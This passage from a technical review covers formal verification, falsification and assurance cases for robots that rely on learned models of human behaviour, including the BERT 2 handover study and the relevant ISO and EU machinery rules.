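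In Sadigh's method, though, "no solution" means only that no plan fixed in advance works. Suppose a person may pass a robot on its left or its right, and the robot has to move to the other side. No fixed plan works in both cases, but a robot that watches the person first may have time to choose correctly. Replanning doesn't remove this limitation, because each new plan must again work against every w without reacting to it. The method can therefore reject problems that a reactive controller could solve.

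### Using counterexamples to narrow the human behaviour set

If the controller fails only against behaviour that people never show, it may be the behaviour set that needs changing. Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, keep the controller fixed and learn the set in a loop:

1. Allow every action that is physically possible.
2. Search for a run in which the controller violates its specification.
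3. Take important moments from the failed run and label them "not seen in people". Label the moments in real recordings "seen in people".
4. Fit a boundary between the two groups that keeps every recorded human action on the permitted side. Allow only actions on that side, and return to step 2.

The boundary depends on the situation. For a driver behind an automated car that is changing lanes, it is a maximum acceleration that varies with the gap, the speeds and the automated car's heading. If a real driver has taken the action that makes the controller fail, step 4 can't exclude it, and the controller needs repair.

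A *support vector machine* fits the boundary by separating two groups of points with a plane in a space of features. If the recordings are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the earlier formula for failures in random runs gives an upper limit on the share of new human actions that fall on the wrong side of one plane. The number of features plus two replaces the number of failures in the formula. With 10 features and 10,000 recordings, the limit is about 0.2% at 95% confidence. The limit is higher if the boundary consists of several planes.

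The lane-change test used human data from a database of more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving. The controller had to finish the lane change in time without colliding or leaving the road. With only physical limits in place, the falsifier made the driver behind accelerate and block the lane change. After four rounds of learning, the falsifier found no more failures. When the researchers removed the controller's collision-avoidance constraint, the falsifier found a crash. The method took about 30 seconds per run on average.

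They also tested the method on two simulated robots that had to stay within communication range, with no people involved. One robot spiralled in a direction that depended on which half of the area it was in. The method located the dividing line to within 0.003 of its true position and found no failures after five rounds, but took about 83 minutes.

This method uses counterexamples to revise the assumptions about people, then uses the new assumptions to limit the search for further counterexamples. Chen and colleagues call the controller verified, but their falsifier, S-TaLiRo, samples at random and may have missed a failure inside the final set. The statistical bound also requires independent data, but successive moments of one drive are closely related.

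Letting failures decide which actions to exclude carries a further danger. Near-collisions are rare in recordings, so there may be no recorded human action in those situations to stop the boundary from excluding dangerous behaviour. The 0.2% of actions outside the set could include most of those that cause crashes.

### A driver model from broken traffic norms

Sohani, Oh and Wang (2019), in *A Data-driven, Falsification-based Model of Human Driver Behavior*, also use a falsifier to produce examples of "non-human" driving, but they use it to test a description of drivers instead of a robot's controller. They want to know how hard a driver approaching a traffic light might brake, so that an automated car can follow safely.

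The study used 556 real trajectories from an intersection in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and four driving norms with numerical thresholds left blank. One norm was that a driver who is close to a light that has been red for some time drives slowly. A program set the thresholds for "close", "some time" and "slowly" as tightly as the recordings allowed. The tightest upper bound on drivers' speed was 25.5 m/s, about 60% over the posted limit.

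The falsifier then generated three-second trajectories that broke these norms: 170 for the speed norm, 7,068 for green lights, 21,784 for yellow and 2,926 for red. The researchers trained neural networks to distinguish real trajectories from generated ones at green and red lights, and the networks were right 99.4% to 99.9% of the time.

Sohani and colleagues suspect that the generated drivers were too easy to tell from real ones. Some switched abruptly from braking at 6 m/s² to accelerating at 3 m/s², which real drivers don't do. A network can detect such jumps without learning the range of human behaviour. The resulting limits on braking were often no tighter than the physical ones. Even the tighter ones could allow more than 5 m/s², which the researchers already consider hard braking.

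In Sohani and colleagues' work, information flows only one way, from recordings to norms to counterexamples to the driver model. They propose a loop as future work. They give no bound on how often a real driver's behavior will fall outside the model, and they didn't use the model to verify a controller.

The recordings also miss rare drivers. If the next driver comes from the same population, there is up to a 1 in 557 chance that they will be faster than everyone recorded. At an intersection with 5,000 cars a day, that could be about nine drivers a day.

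### Using synthesis to find avoidable failures

A falsifier can produce collisions that no controller could have avoided, which are of little use for improving the controller under test. To identify the avoidable ones, Chou, Sahin and colleagues (2018), in *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases*, first calculate a safe set, which contains states from which a controller can avoid a collision as long as the other car's behaviour stays within stated limits. If the tested controller fails from a state in this set under those limits, the failure was provably avoidable.

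The researchers sample starting states from the boundary of the safe set, where mistakes should have the worst consequences, and from its interior. To choose the other car's actions, they also solve the *dual game*, in which the other car tries to force a violation and the tested car tries to prevent it. The solution gives a set of states from which the other car can always force a violation, and a strategy for doing so.

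No state can be in both sets, because the two players can't both be guaranteed to win from it. If a violation is avoidable from the starting state, the dual game therefore has no winning strategy yet, and the method uses a heuristic to push the tested car towards the edge of its permitted states. If the controller makes a mistake and enters the dual set, the winning strategy then forces a violation.

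Chou and colleagues tested an early version of the open-source driving software from Comma AI, a start-up. For cruise control, the specification required a gap of at least 4 metres and a time headway of at least 1.7 seconds. The table shows how often the software violated the full cruise-control specification:

| Behaviour of the car in front | Starts inside the safe set | Starts on its boundary |
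|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 15% | 44% |
| Brakes as hard as the model allows | 29% | 48% |
| Follows the heuristic and the dual game | 29% | 48% |
| Heads for 20 m/s | 43% | 56% |

The software never crashed the car, so these failures were mainly cases of following too closely. Boundary starts were harder for it than interior starts in every row. However, when the car in front braked, one simpler controller crashed from 43% of interior starts and only 32% of boundary starts, because an interior start gave it time to speed up and it then had to slow down from a higher speed.

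For lane keeping, the disturbance was the curvature of the road. On roads designed using the heuristic and the dual game, the unmodified software left the lane in every run. After Chou and colleagues changed one equation in its vehicle model, it left the lane in less than 4% of runs. They had connected the software to a simplified car, and this connection may have caused the original failures. They also warn that the simulation may not reflect performance on a real car.

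S-TaLiRo was also run on the cruise control 100 times and found violations in 68 runs. Of these, 51 started inside the calculated safe set. The other 17 started outside it and have no certificate, so their violations may have been unavoidable.

Engineers can use synthesis to choose where the falsifier starts. If the falsifier finds a failure, the controller needs supervision, and engineers can use the safe set as a safety filter. With this filter, the car provably meets the specification in the model, even if the original controller is unsafe.

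The certificate depends on assumed limits on how hard each car brakes. It assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 0.97 m/s², far less than the 5 m/s² that Sohani and colleagues call hard braking. The safe set also assumes that the automated car brakes at no more than about 2.9 m/s², for comfort, although its brakes can deliver 7.9 m/s². A failure outside the set may therefore be avoidable with full braking. Neither test used human driving data.

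### Using a model checker to direct the search

A model checker can examine every path through a small graph, but a robot's learned controller has far too many states for that. In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) group similar states together so that the checker can work on a simplified controller. They then use its risk estimates to direct a search on the original:

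1. Record runs of the controller, group similar states, and draw a graph of how the controller moves between the groups.
2. Train a neural network to estimate the risk in each state, and label the groups safe or unsafe.
3. Use a model checker called Storm to test whether the controller reaches its goal without entering an unsafe group, with at least a required probability.
4. If Storm finds no violation, start simulated runs from the states with the highest estimated risk.
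5. During these runs, check whether five other networks disagree about the current state. If they largely agree, the state probably resembles the recorded data, so alter it to make it less familiar.

The researchers tested this on two navigation tasks and a simulated patient who needs insulin. None of the tasks included a person moving around a robot, and the study used no data on human behaviour.

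Storm found 5 to 11 violations per task, while the search found 94 in a maze and 86 in the other navigation task. In the insulin task, another search method found the most violations, 100, but they were much closer to the recorded data. New kinds of failure are more useful to engineers than more examples of a known one.

Storm's results depended heavily on how the program grouped the states. With a standard clustering method, Storm found two violations in one navigation task and none in the maze or the insulin task. The standard groups represented the controller's decisions less accurately, so finding no violations might only mean that the graph was poor.

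The same problem appeared when the researchers added a filter that switched to a cautious controller in risky states. Storm then found no violations in either navigation task, but the search still found 63 in the maze and 57 in the other task, about a third fewer than before. An engineer who relied on Storm alone would have declared both controllers safe.

Le and colleagues state a guarantee that the method misses a violation with probability at most δ. It requires that

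- every unsafe run appears in the graph or begins in a group marked as high-risk
- the risk estimate is accurate to within a fixed error in every state
- the five networks recognise unfamiliar states, except with probability δ.

These are strong assumptions about networks trained on limited data, and the paper doesn't show that they hold for its tasks. The proof sketch also doesn't account for the limited number of simulated runs, so a search that stops early can miss a failure even if all three assumptions hold.

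Some of the violations may also be false alarms. The algorithm records a violation when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, even if no collision follows. And altering a state directly may produce a state that the robot could never reach. Before engineers change the controller, it would be worth replaying each violation from an ordinary starting state to see which ones are real counterexamples.

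### Mining counterexamples to train a safety filter

Counterexamples can also correct a neural network that wrongly marks some unsafe states as safe. Jang and Xiao train a network W that should err only towards caution. Let ℓ be the safety margin, f the dynamics and τ the time remaining. W never marks an unsafe state as safe if it meets two conditions:

- W(x, τ) ≤ ℓ(x) everywhere
- wherever W(x, τ) ≥ 0, some robot action u gives ∇W · f(x, u) − ∂W/∂τ ≥ 0.

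The expression in the second condition is the rate at which W changes as the robot moves and time passes. If W starts at zero or above, the robot can therefore keep it from falling. The margin is at least as large as W, so the margin never becomes negative.

The network meets the first condition by design, apart from a small smoothing error, because it subtracts a positive amount from the margin. It has to learn to meet the second. Training penalises violations of it and rewards high values of W, which enlarge the safe set.

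Random training scenes rarely contain the difficult obstacle arrangements where violations occur. A separate program therefore scans 4,096 random arrangements at a time, adjusts them to make the violations worse, and adds the worst 64 to the training data. The approach works for scenes of any size because the robot can't reach distant obstacles within the time horizon, so the network needs to cover only a small window around the robot, with at most six round obstacles.

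Jang and Xiao measured how often the second condition failed at two million new points:

| Training | Violations |
|---|---|
| Without mining | 0.216% |
| Without mining, but with more random points | 0.161% |
| With mining | 0.079% |

So the improvement comes mostly from choosing difficult cases, and less from having more data.

They tested the full method on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid gives nearly exact answers. In nine kinds of scene with at most six obstacles per window, the network marked no unsafe state as safe, within the grid's tolerance, and the car never collided. The network still marked 96.7% to 99.9% of the true safe set as safe. Each of the six rival methods marked unsafe states as safe or had collisions in some scenes.

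More crowded scenes required merging obstacles into larger ones. In one of these scenes, the network wrongly marked 784 grid points as safe. All of them involved merged obstacles larger than any in training, and an automatic check can flag such obstacles.

The method also worked on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, too many for grid-based computation. The quadrotor collided in 0.004% to 0.16% of runs, depending on the setting, compared with 0.05% to 0.60% for the better of two competing methods. In the densest setting, though, the network classified as safe only 79% of the states that a reference search had found to be safe.

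Here the theory defines what counts as an error, and the counterexamples show where the network needs more training. The final network still violates the second condition at some points, and Jang and Xiao do not claim formal soundness. Engineers would have to verify that condition everywhere before using the network's safe set as a proof.

The obstacles are also fixed, and neither experiment includes people. Adding a person would require checking the second condition against the worst action that person could take, and it would require a larger window. The quadrotor considers obstacles within 2.5 metres, but someone walking at 1.42 m/s could matter from 3.9 metres away, because they could cover 1.42 metres in the one second that the filter looks ahead.

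## From separate results to an argument that the whole system is safe

To show that a robot is safe in a particular shop or factory, someone has to combine even a perfect proof about its safety filter with evidence about the people there, the robot's sensors and its software. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, with evidence and stated assumptions, that a system is safe enough for a given use.

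The argument starts from one broad claim, such as "this robot will not injure anyone in this warehouse". Engineers divide it into smaller claims until a proof, a test or a measurement can support each one directly. They can draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that links claims to evidence and assumptions.

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work that recommends accompanying the safety argument with a separate *confidence argument*, which gives reasons to trust the evidence. For example, if the safety argument includes a model checker's finding of no violation, the confidence argument would give reasons to think that the model resembles the real robot.

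The safety case for a traditional industrial robot can be short. As Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) explain in *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, factories kept such robots in closed areas and only had to show that the isolation worked. The case has to cover how the robot moves and what the workers do only when no fence keeps them apart.

### Five claims about a robot that predicts people

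If a robot relies on a learned human model, its assurance case needs at least these claims:

1. The specification rules out the harm that matters.
2. The human behaviour set covers the people the robot will meet.
3. The controller meets the specification for every behaviour in that set.
4. The robot's software, sensors and motors work as the model assumes.
5. If an assumption fails, the robot detects this early enough to stay safe.

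No proof can establish that a specification is the right one, because every proof starts from a specification. Synthesis can show that two requirements conflict, and a falsifier can find runs that barely satisfy the specification, which people can watch and judge. Injury reports may reveal harm that the specification allows, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that the specification is right. A monitor that checks the same specification won't detect this harm, so the robot should also record events such as unexpected contact.

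The claim about the human behaviour set depends mostly on data, and verification can show which data to collect. In the roadside example, a car at 5 m/s is safe if nobody walks faster than 2 m/s, so researchers need to measure walking speed. If 1,000 randomly chosen pedestrians all stay below that speed, at most 0.3% of pedestrians exceed it, with 95% confidence. A falsifier can find how far people must depart from the learned model before the robot fails, and researchers can compare this with an estimated δ. The claim fails if the population changes, for example when a scooter-hire scheme opens nearby. A monitor can count how often people's behaviour falls outside the set and show when the data is out of date.

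A proof can establish the claim about the controller for a modelled system, while a probabilistic certificate covers only people who behave like those in its test runs. A falsifier can check a proof by searching a more detailed simulation for counterexamples. Finding one within the human behaviour set would show that the proof's model left something out. Engineers can also use recordings of real people as further test cases and logs of near misses to decide where to search next.

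If the search finds nothing, the value of that result depends on how good the search is. Engineers can measure this by planting flaws for it to find. *Simulation-Based Testing for Early Safety Validation of Robot Systems* (In Compliance Magazine, 2020) describes such a test on a simulated robot cell with fences, a laser scanner and a light curtain. The researchers made three versions of the cell, each with one deliberate flaw, such as a missing piece of fence that let a worker lean around and reach the moving robot.

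The search controlled the worker, choosing eight actions in a row from 30 combinations of walking and bending. Each run allowed 200 attempts. Two adaptive search methods found the flaw in 57 of 60 runs, while random search found it in 14 of 30. If a cell has a 50% chance of containing a flaw of this kind, one unsuccessful adaptive search lowers that chance to about 5%, while one unsuccessful random search lowers it only to about 35%. These figures may not apply to other kinds of flaw, and planting flaws can't measure how often a search would find the kinds nobody has thought of.

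To show that the real robot works as the model assumes, engineers can prove properties of its code, as Rashid did for a monitor, and run the same control program in simulation and on the robot. They can also test how the sensors respond to people. While the robot runs, a monitor can check for missing sensor data or slow computation. A single crash of the control program can invalidate the claim that the robot works as the model assumes.

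A monitor supports the claim of detection in time only if it raises the alarm while the fallback still works, so a correct alarm that comes half a second too late isn't enough. Verification can calculate the last moment at which the fallback works, and a falsifier can search for behaviour that looks normal until just after that moment. Recordings show how abruptly people change what they are doing, and a calculation like Bajcsy's gives the shortest time in which the robot could notice the change.

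A made-up example shows how the claims combine. Suppose that

- at most 0.3% of pedestrians fall outside the human behaviour set
- the controller fails in at most 0.1% of encounters with the others
- faults in software or sensors cause at most another 0.01% of encounters to fail.

The chance that at least one of these problems occurs is at most the sum of their chances, so at most 0.41% of encounters fail. A perfect proof that eliminated the 0.1% would reduce the total only to 0.31%. A monitor that handles nine in ten of the unexpected pedestrians in time would reduce it from 0.41% to 0.14% without any improvement to the controller. None of these figures includes the possibility that the specification is wrong.

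### One handover, checked in three ways

Webster and colleagues examined one task with a model checker, a simulator and human volunteers. They call the approach *corroborative* verification and validation. If the methods give conflicting results, the engineers look for the error in the models, the requirements or the tools, correct it and try again.

In the task, BERT 2, a humanoid robot with only an upper body, hands an object to a person while the two assemble a table together. The robot picks up the object, holds it out and announces that it is ready. The person confirms, looks at the object and pulls gently. The robot then checks the person's gaze, the pressure on its own fingers and the position of the person's hand. It lets go if all three are right within a time limit, and otherwise keeps hold of the object.

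The main requirement was that handovers succeed at least 95% of the time in a factory, or 60% in a research laboratory. The researchers used

- a model of about 300 lines for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities
- a simulator that ran the robot's real control code with a simulated head and hand
- 100 handovers with the real robot, ten for each of ten volunteers.

Eight of the volunteers had a background in robotics. They all practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and the researchers asked them to try to succeed in every test.

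At first the methods gave very different success rates: 99.9995% from the PRISM model checker, 80% from the simulator and 88% from the tests with volunteers. An engineer who used only PRISM would have concluded that the robot was good enough for the factory.

One reason was that PRISM's model didn't include the robot dropping the object. The simulator did, but the object fell in 20% of simulated runs, compared with only 3 of 100 tests of the robot on its own and 2 of the 100 handovers with volunteers.

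The other ten failures came from sensing. In three, the motion-tracking system misjudged where the object was. In seven, the pressure check failed because the volunteer pulled more gently than usual. The simulated person had always pulled with at least 5 newtons, so the simulator's human behaviour set had left out some ordinary people. The researchers lowered the minimum to 1 newton by trial and error and corrected other details. In the corrected simulator, 439 of 500 runs succeeded, or 87.8%.

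Those 500 runs also revealed a problem that had not occurred in the 100 handovers with volunteers. In one run, the control program crashed because the robot's motion planner did not respond in time, and the program had no way to recover.

The researchers then corrected the PRISM model step by step:

| Change to the model | Calculated success rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 99.9995% |
| Use the sensor error rates measured with volunteers | 99.9995% |
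| Allow one reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
| Add a 2% chance of dropping the object | 88.2% |
| Add a 0.2% chance of the program crashing | 88.0% |

Better error rates alone made almost no difference. The original model let the robot take new readings for up to 100 seconds and treated each one as an independent chance to succeed, so the robot nearly always got three good readings eventually. But a person who pulls too gently may well keep pulling too gently, so the model was wrong to treat the readings as independent, and more precise error rates could not have fixed that.

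### What the agreement was worth

The final results were 88.0%, 87.8% and 88.0%. Webster and colleagues report an average of 87.9% ± 0.1% and conclude that the three methods together justify more confidence than any one alone.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had adjusted both models to match the volunteers. PRISM's last figure is essentially a product of measured success rates:

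0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.880

The first three come from the experiments with volunteers and the last from the simulator. The ±0.1% therefore measures how closely the researchers fitted the models, not how accurately they know the robot's success rate. If the 100 handovers were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to 94%, which still excludes the rate the factory requires. A better test would be to fit the models to data from five volunteers and then predict the results of the other five.

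The disagreements were more informative, because they led the researchers to errors in both models.

The researchers also checked seven other requirements, without trying to make the methods agree:

| Requirement | Volunteers | Simulator | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hand over if the person isn't ready | never arose | 53 of 53 | 100% |
| Hand over if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
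| Decide within a time limit | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 100% |
| Release, refuse or time out | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 99.8% |
| Don't close the hand if the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | not modelled |
| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | not modelled |
| Move the hand slower than 250 mm/s within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | never arose | not modelled |

The simulator's perfect score for handing over to a person who is ready came from a mistake in the specification. The check treated a person as ready only if the sensors reported it, so a sensor that missed a ready person could never count as a failure.

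PRISM's 100% result for not handing over too early is even less informative. The volunteers were always ready, so the experiments provided no data on how often the sensors wrongly report that someone is ready, and the researchers set that rate to zero. They also assumed that the modelled person always looks, pulls and places their hand correctly. The model therefore provides almost no information about what happens when a person isn't ready, which is the case the requirement covers. Engineers can catch such empty results by first using the model checker to test whether the dangerous situation can occur in the model.

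### Proofs about imperfect models of people

The handover study gives some support to the objection that a proof about a poor human model creates false confidence. A result of "Verified, 100%" is easy to remember and repeat, but the assumptions behind it may be in a file that few people read.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, agree that modelling people is a serious obstacle. When engineers verify software such as a device driver, they can usually assume that its surroundings may do anything within a few constraints. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. If the model of the surroundings allows too much, verification produces too many false alarms to be useful. A learned model can be narrower, but its accuracy is uncertain.

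They recommend including the uncertainty of the learned parameters in the model, so that verification and control both take it into account. They also recommend writing specifications for the whole system. It's hard to define correct pedestrian recognition mathematically, but easy to require that a moving car keep a minimum distance from every object.

Their main proposal for unpredictable surroundings is that designers identify assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the robot can check while it runs. Ideally these would be the weakest sufficient assumptions, but the proposal allows stronger ones if a monitor can check them efficiently and a human operator can understand them. The model of people then doesn't have to be right about everyone, as long as the robot detects in time when the model is wrong.

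Kress-Gazit and colleagues, who include Sadigh, are more sceptical about complete proofs. They consider it unrealistic to verify a whole human-robot system, because physical systems are uncertain and people differ in their characteristics and behaviour. They still want formal models, because writing one forces designers to state their assumptions about the person, the robot and the surroundings. Stating these assumptions shows where a guarantee stops applying and helps designers plan for situations it doesn't cover.

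A simple human model might be enough for some purposes. Driver-assistance systems, for example, can suggest a break when they detect staring or a lack of eye movement. Such a model can't predict what a driver will do next, but it can trigger a safety measure in many situations.

Testing has hidden assumptions too. The handover experiments assumed trained, cooperative people, and the simulator assumed a firm pull. PRISM's assumptions were at least written down as named probabilities, which made them easy to compare with the experiments. The objection is therefore strongest when nobody makes that comparison, or when there is no data to compare with, as with people who weren't ready. The assurance case should then present the proof as a result about the model and show the claim about people as unsupported.

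### What current methods can handle

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. They find a trade-off between the strength of a guarantee and the size of the system it can cover. Methods that reduce the robot's surroundings to a finite set of states are the most formal but scale worst. Reachability analysis scales moderately well. Methods based on certificates, such as barrier functions, scale best but establish only specific properties.

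Many verification tools handle only neural networks with a simple layered structure and shallow or moderate depth. The most advanced robot controllers increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which are much harder to analyse. An assurance case for such a robot may therefore have to rely on a proof about a small safety filter, assuming that the large network could output any action.

Runtime monitors have already worked on real robots with one or two arms. Many of them work without a precise specification. They look for unfamiliar states or known types of failure, or ask a vision-language model to judge what is happening. These monitors can be useful, but it's hard to state exactly what they guarantee. For long tasks in uncertain surroundings, Manganaris and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees over short periods the most feasible option.

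Combining proofs about separate components also remains difficult. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues noted that no theory existed for deriving guarantees about AI-based systems from guarantees about their parts. Researchers have since used contracts, in which each robot in a group guarantees something as long as the others meet stated assumptions. According to the 2026 survey, nobody has yet applied contracts to learned controllers at the scale practical use requires.

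### What standards and law ask for

The main international standard for industrial robots in their workplaces is ISO 10218-2:2025, published in Britain as BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). Its clause on verification and validation covers guards, protective devices, the settings of safety functions and limits on contact with the human body. A long annex describes ways to check the design and protective measures. No clause or annex title mentions formal proof or a learned model of the worker.

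The standard limits human behaviour partly by limiting who is present. It applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people allowed in are working adults. A robot in a shop would encounter children and untrained customers.

For shared work, the standard's methods include *speed and separation monitoring*, which keeps the robot far enough from the worker for its current speed, and *power and force limiting*, which allows contact but limits how hard the robot can press. Neither method needs a prediction of where the worker will go next. The standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a particular application can be validated as collaborative, since an arm that is safe when handing over a cardboard box may be dangerous when handing over a knife.

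*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces a 2006 directive on machinery and applies from 20 January 2027. It will cover many factory robots but not self-driving cars, because it excludes motor vehicles. Standards for cars include ISO 21448, on hazards that arise without any malfunction, and UL 4600, on safety cases for autonomous products.

The Regulation requires a risk assessment. Manufacturers must allow for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. Reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations. Where people and machines share a space, protection against contact must suit that arrangement and address the psychological stress it may cause.

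The control system requirements in Regulation 2023/1230 state what must not happen, but do not specify whether the manufacturer should show this by proof, testing or both. The technical details come mainly from European standards, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. The manufacturer also has to decide which human behaviour counts as "foreseeable". A worker who reaches in to free a jammed part seems foreseeable, but whether the rule covers someone who sprints towards the robot may depend on the workplace.

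The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* makes third-party assessment compulsory for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and for machines that have such systems built in. A robot that plans with a learned human model but relies on an ordinary laser scanner for safety may fall outside this requirement, because the learned part doesn't perform the safety function.

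The draft guidance of 2014 assumed that experts could predict every hazard before a robot started work. Eder and colleagues foresaw that this assumption wouldn't fit robots that keep learning new tasks from their users. They suggested moving part of the assurance to run time, when a monitor has to check only the behaviour the robot is about to adopt, not every behaviour it could learn.

The Regulation requires much of the safety work to be done before deployment. The risk assessment must include hazards foreseeable from the machine's intended evolution, and the machine may not change its own settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations, even while learning. If a robot used a filter like that of Huriot and colleagues, which adjusts how conservative it is as it runs, the manufacturer would probably have to set fixed limits on the adjustment and show that the robot is safe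 at every setting within them.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to record data on their software's safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. The stated purpose is to let authorities check that the machine conforms to the rules. The same records could show how often people behaved outside the set of behaviours assumed for them, but that provision doesn't require the manufacturer to use the records this way.
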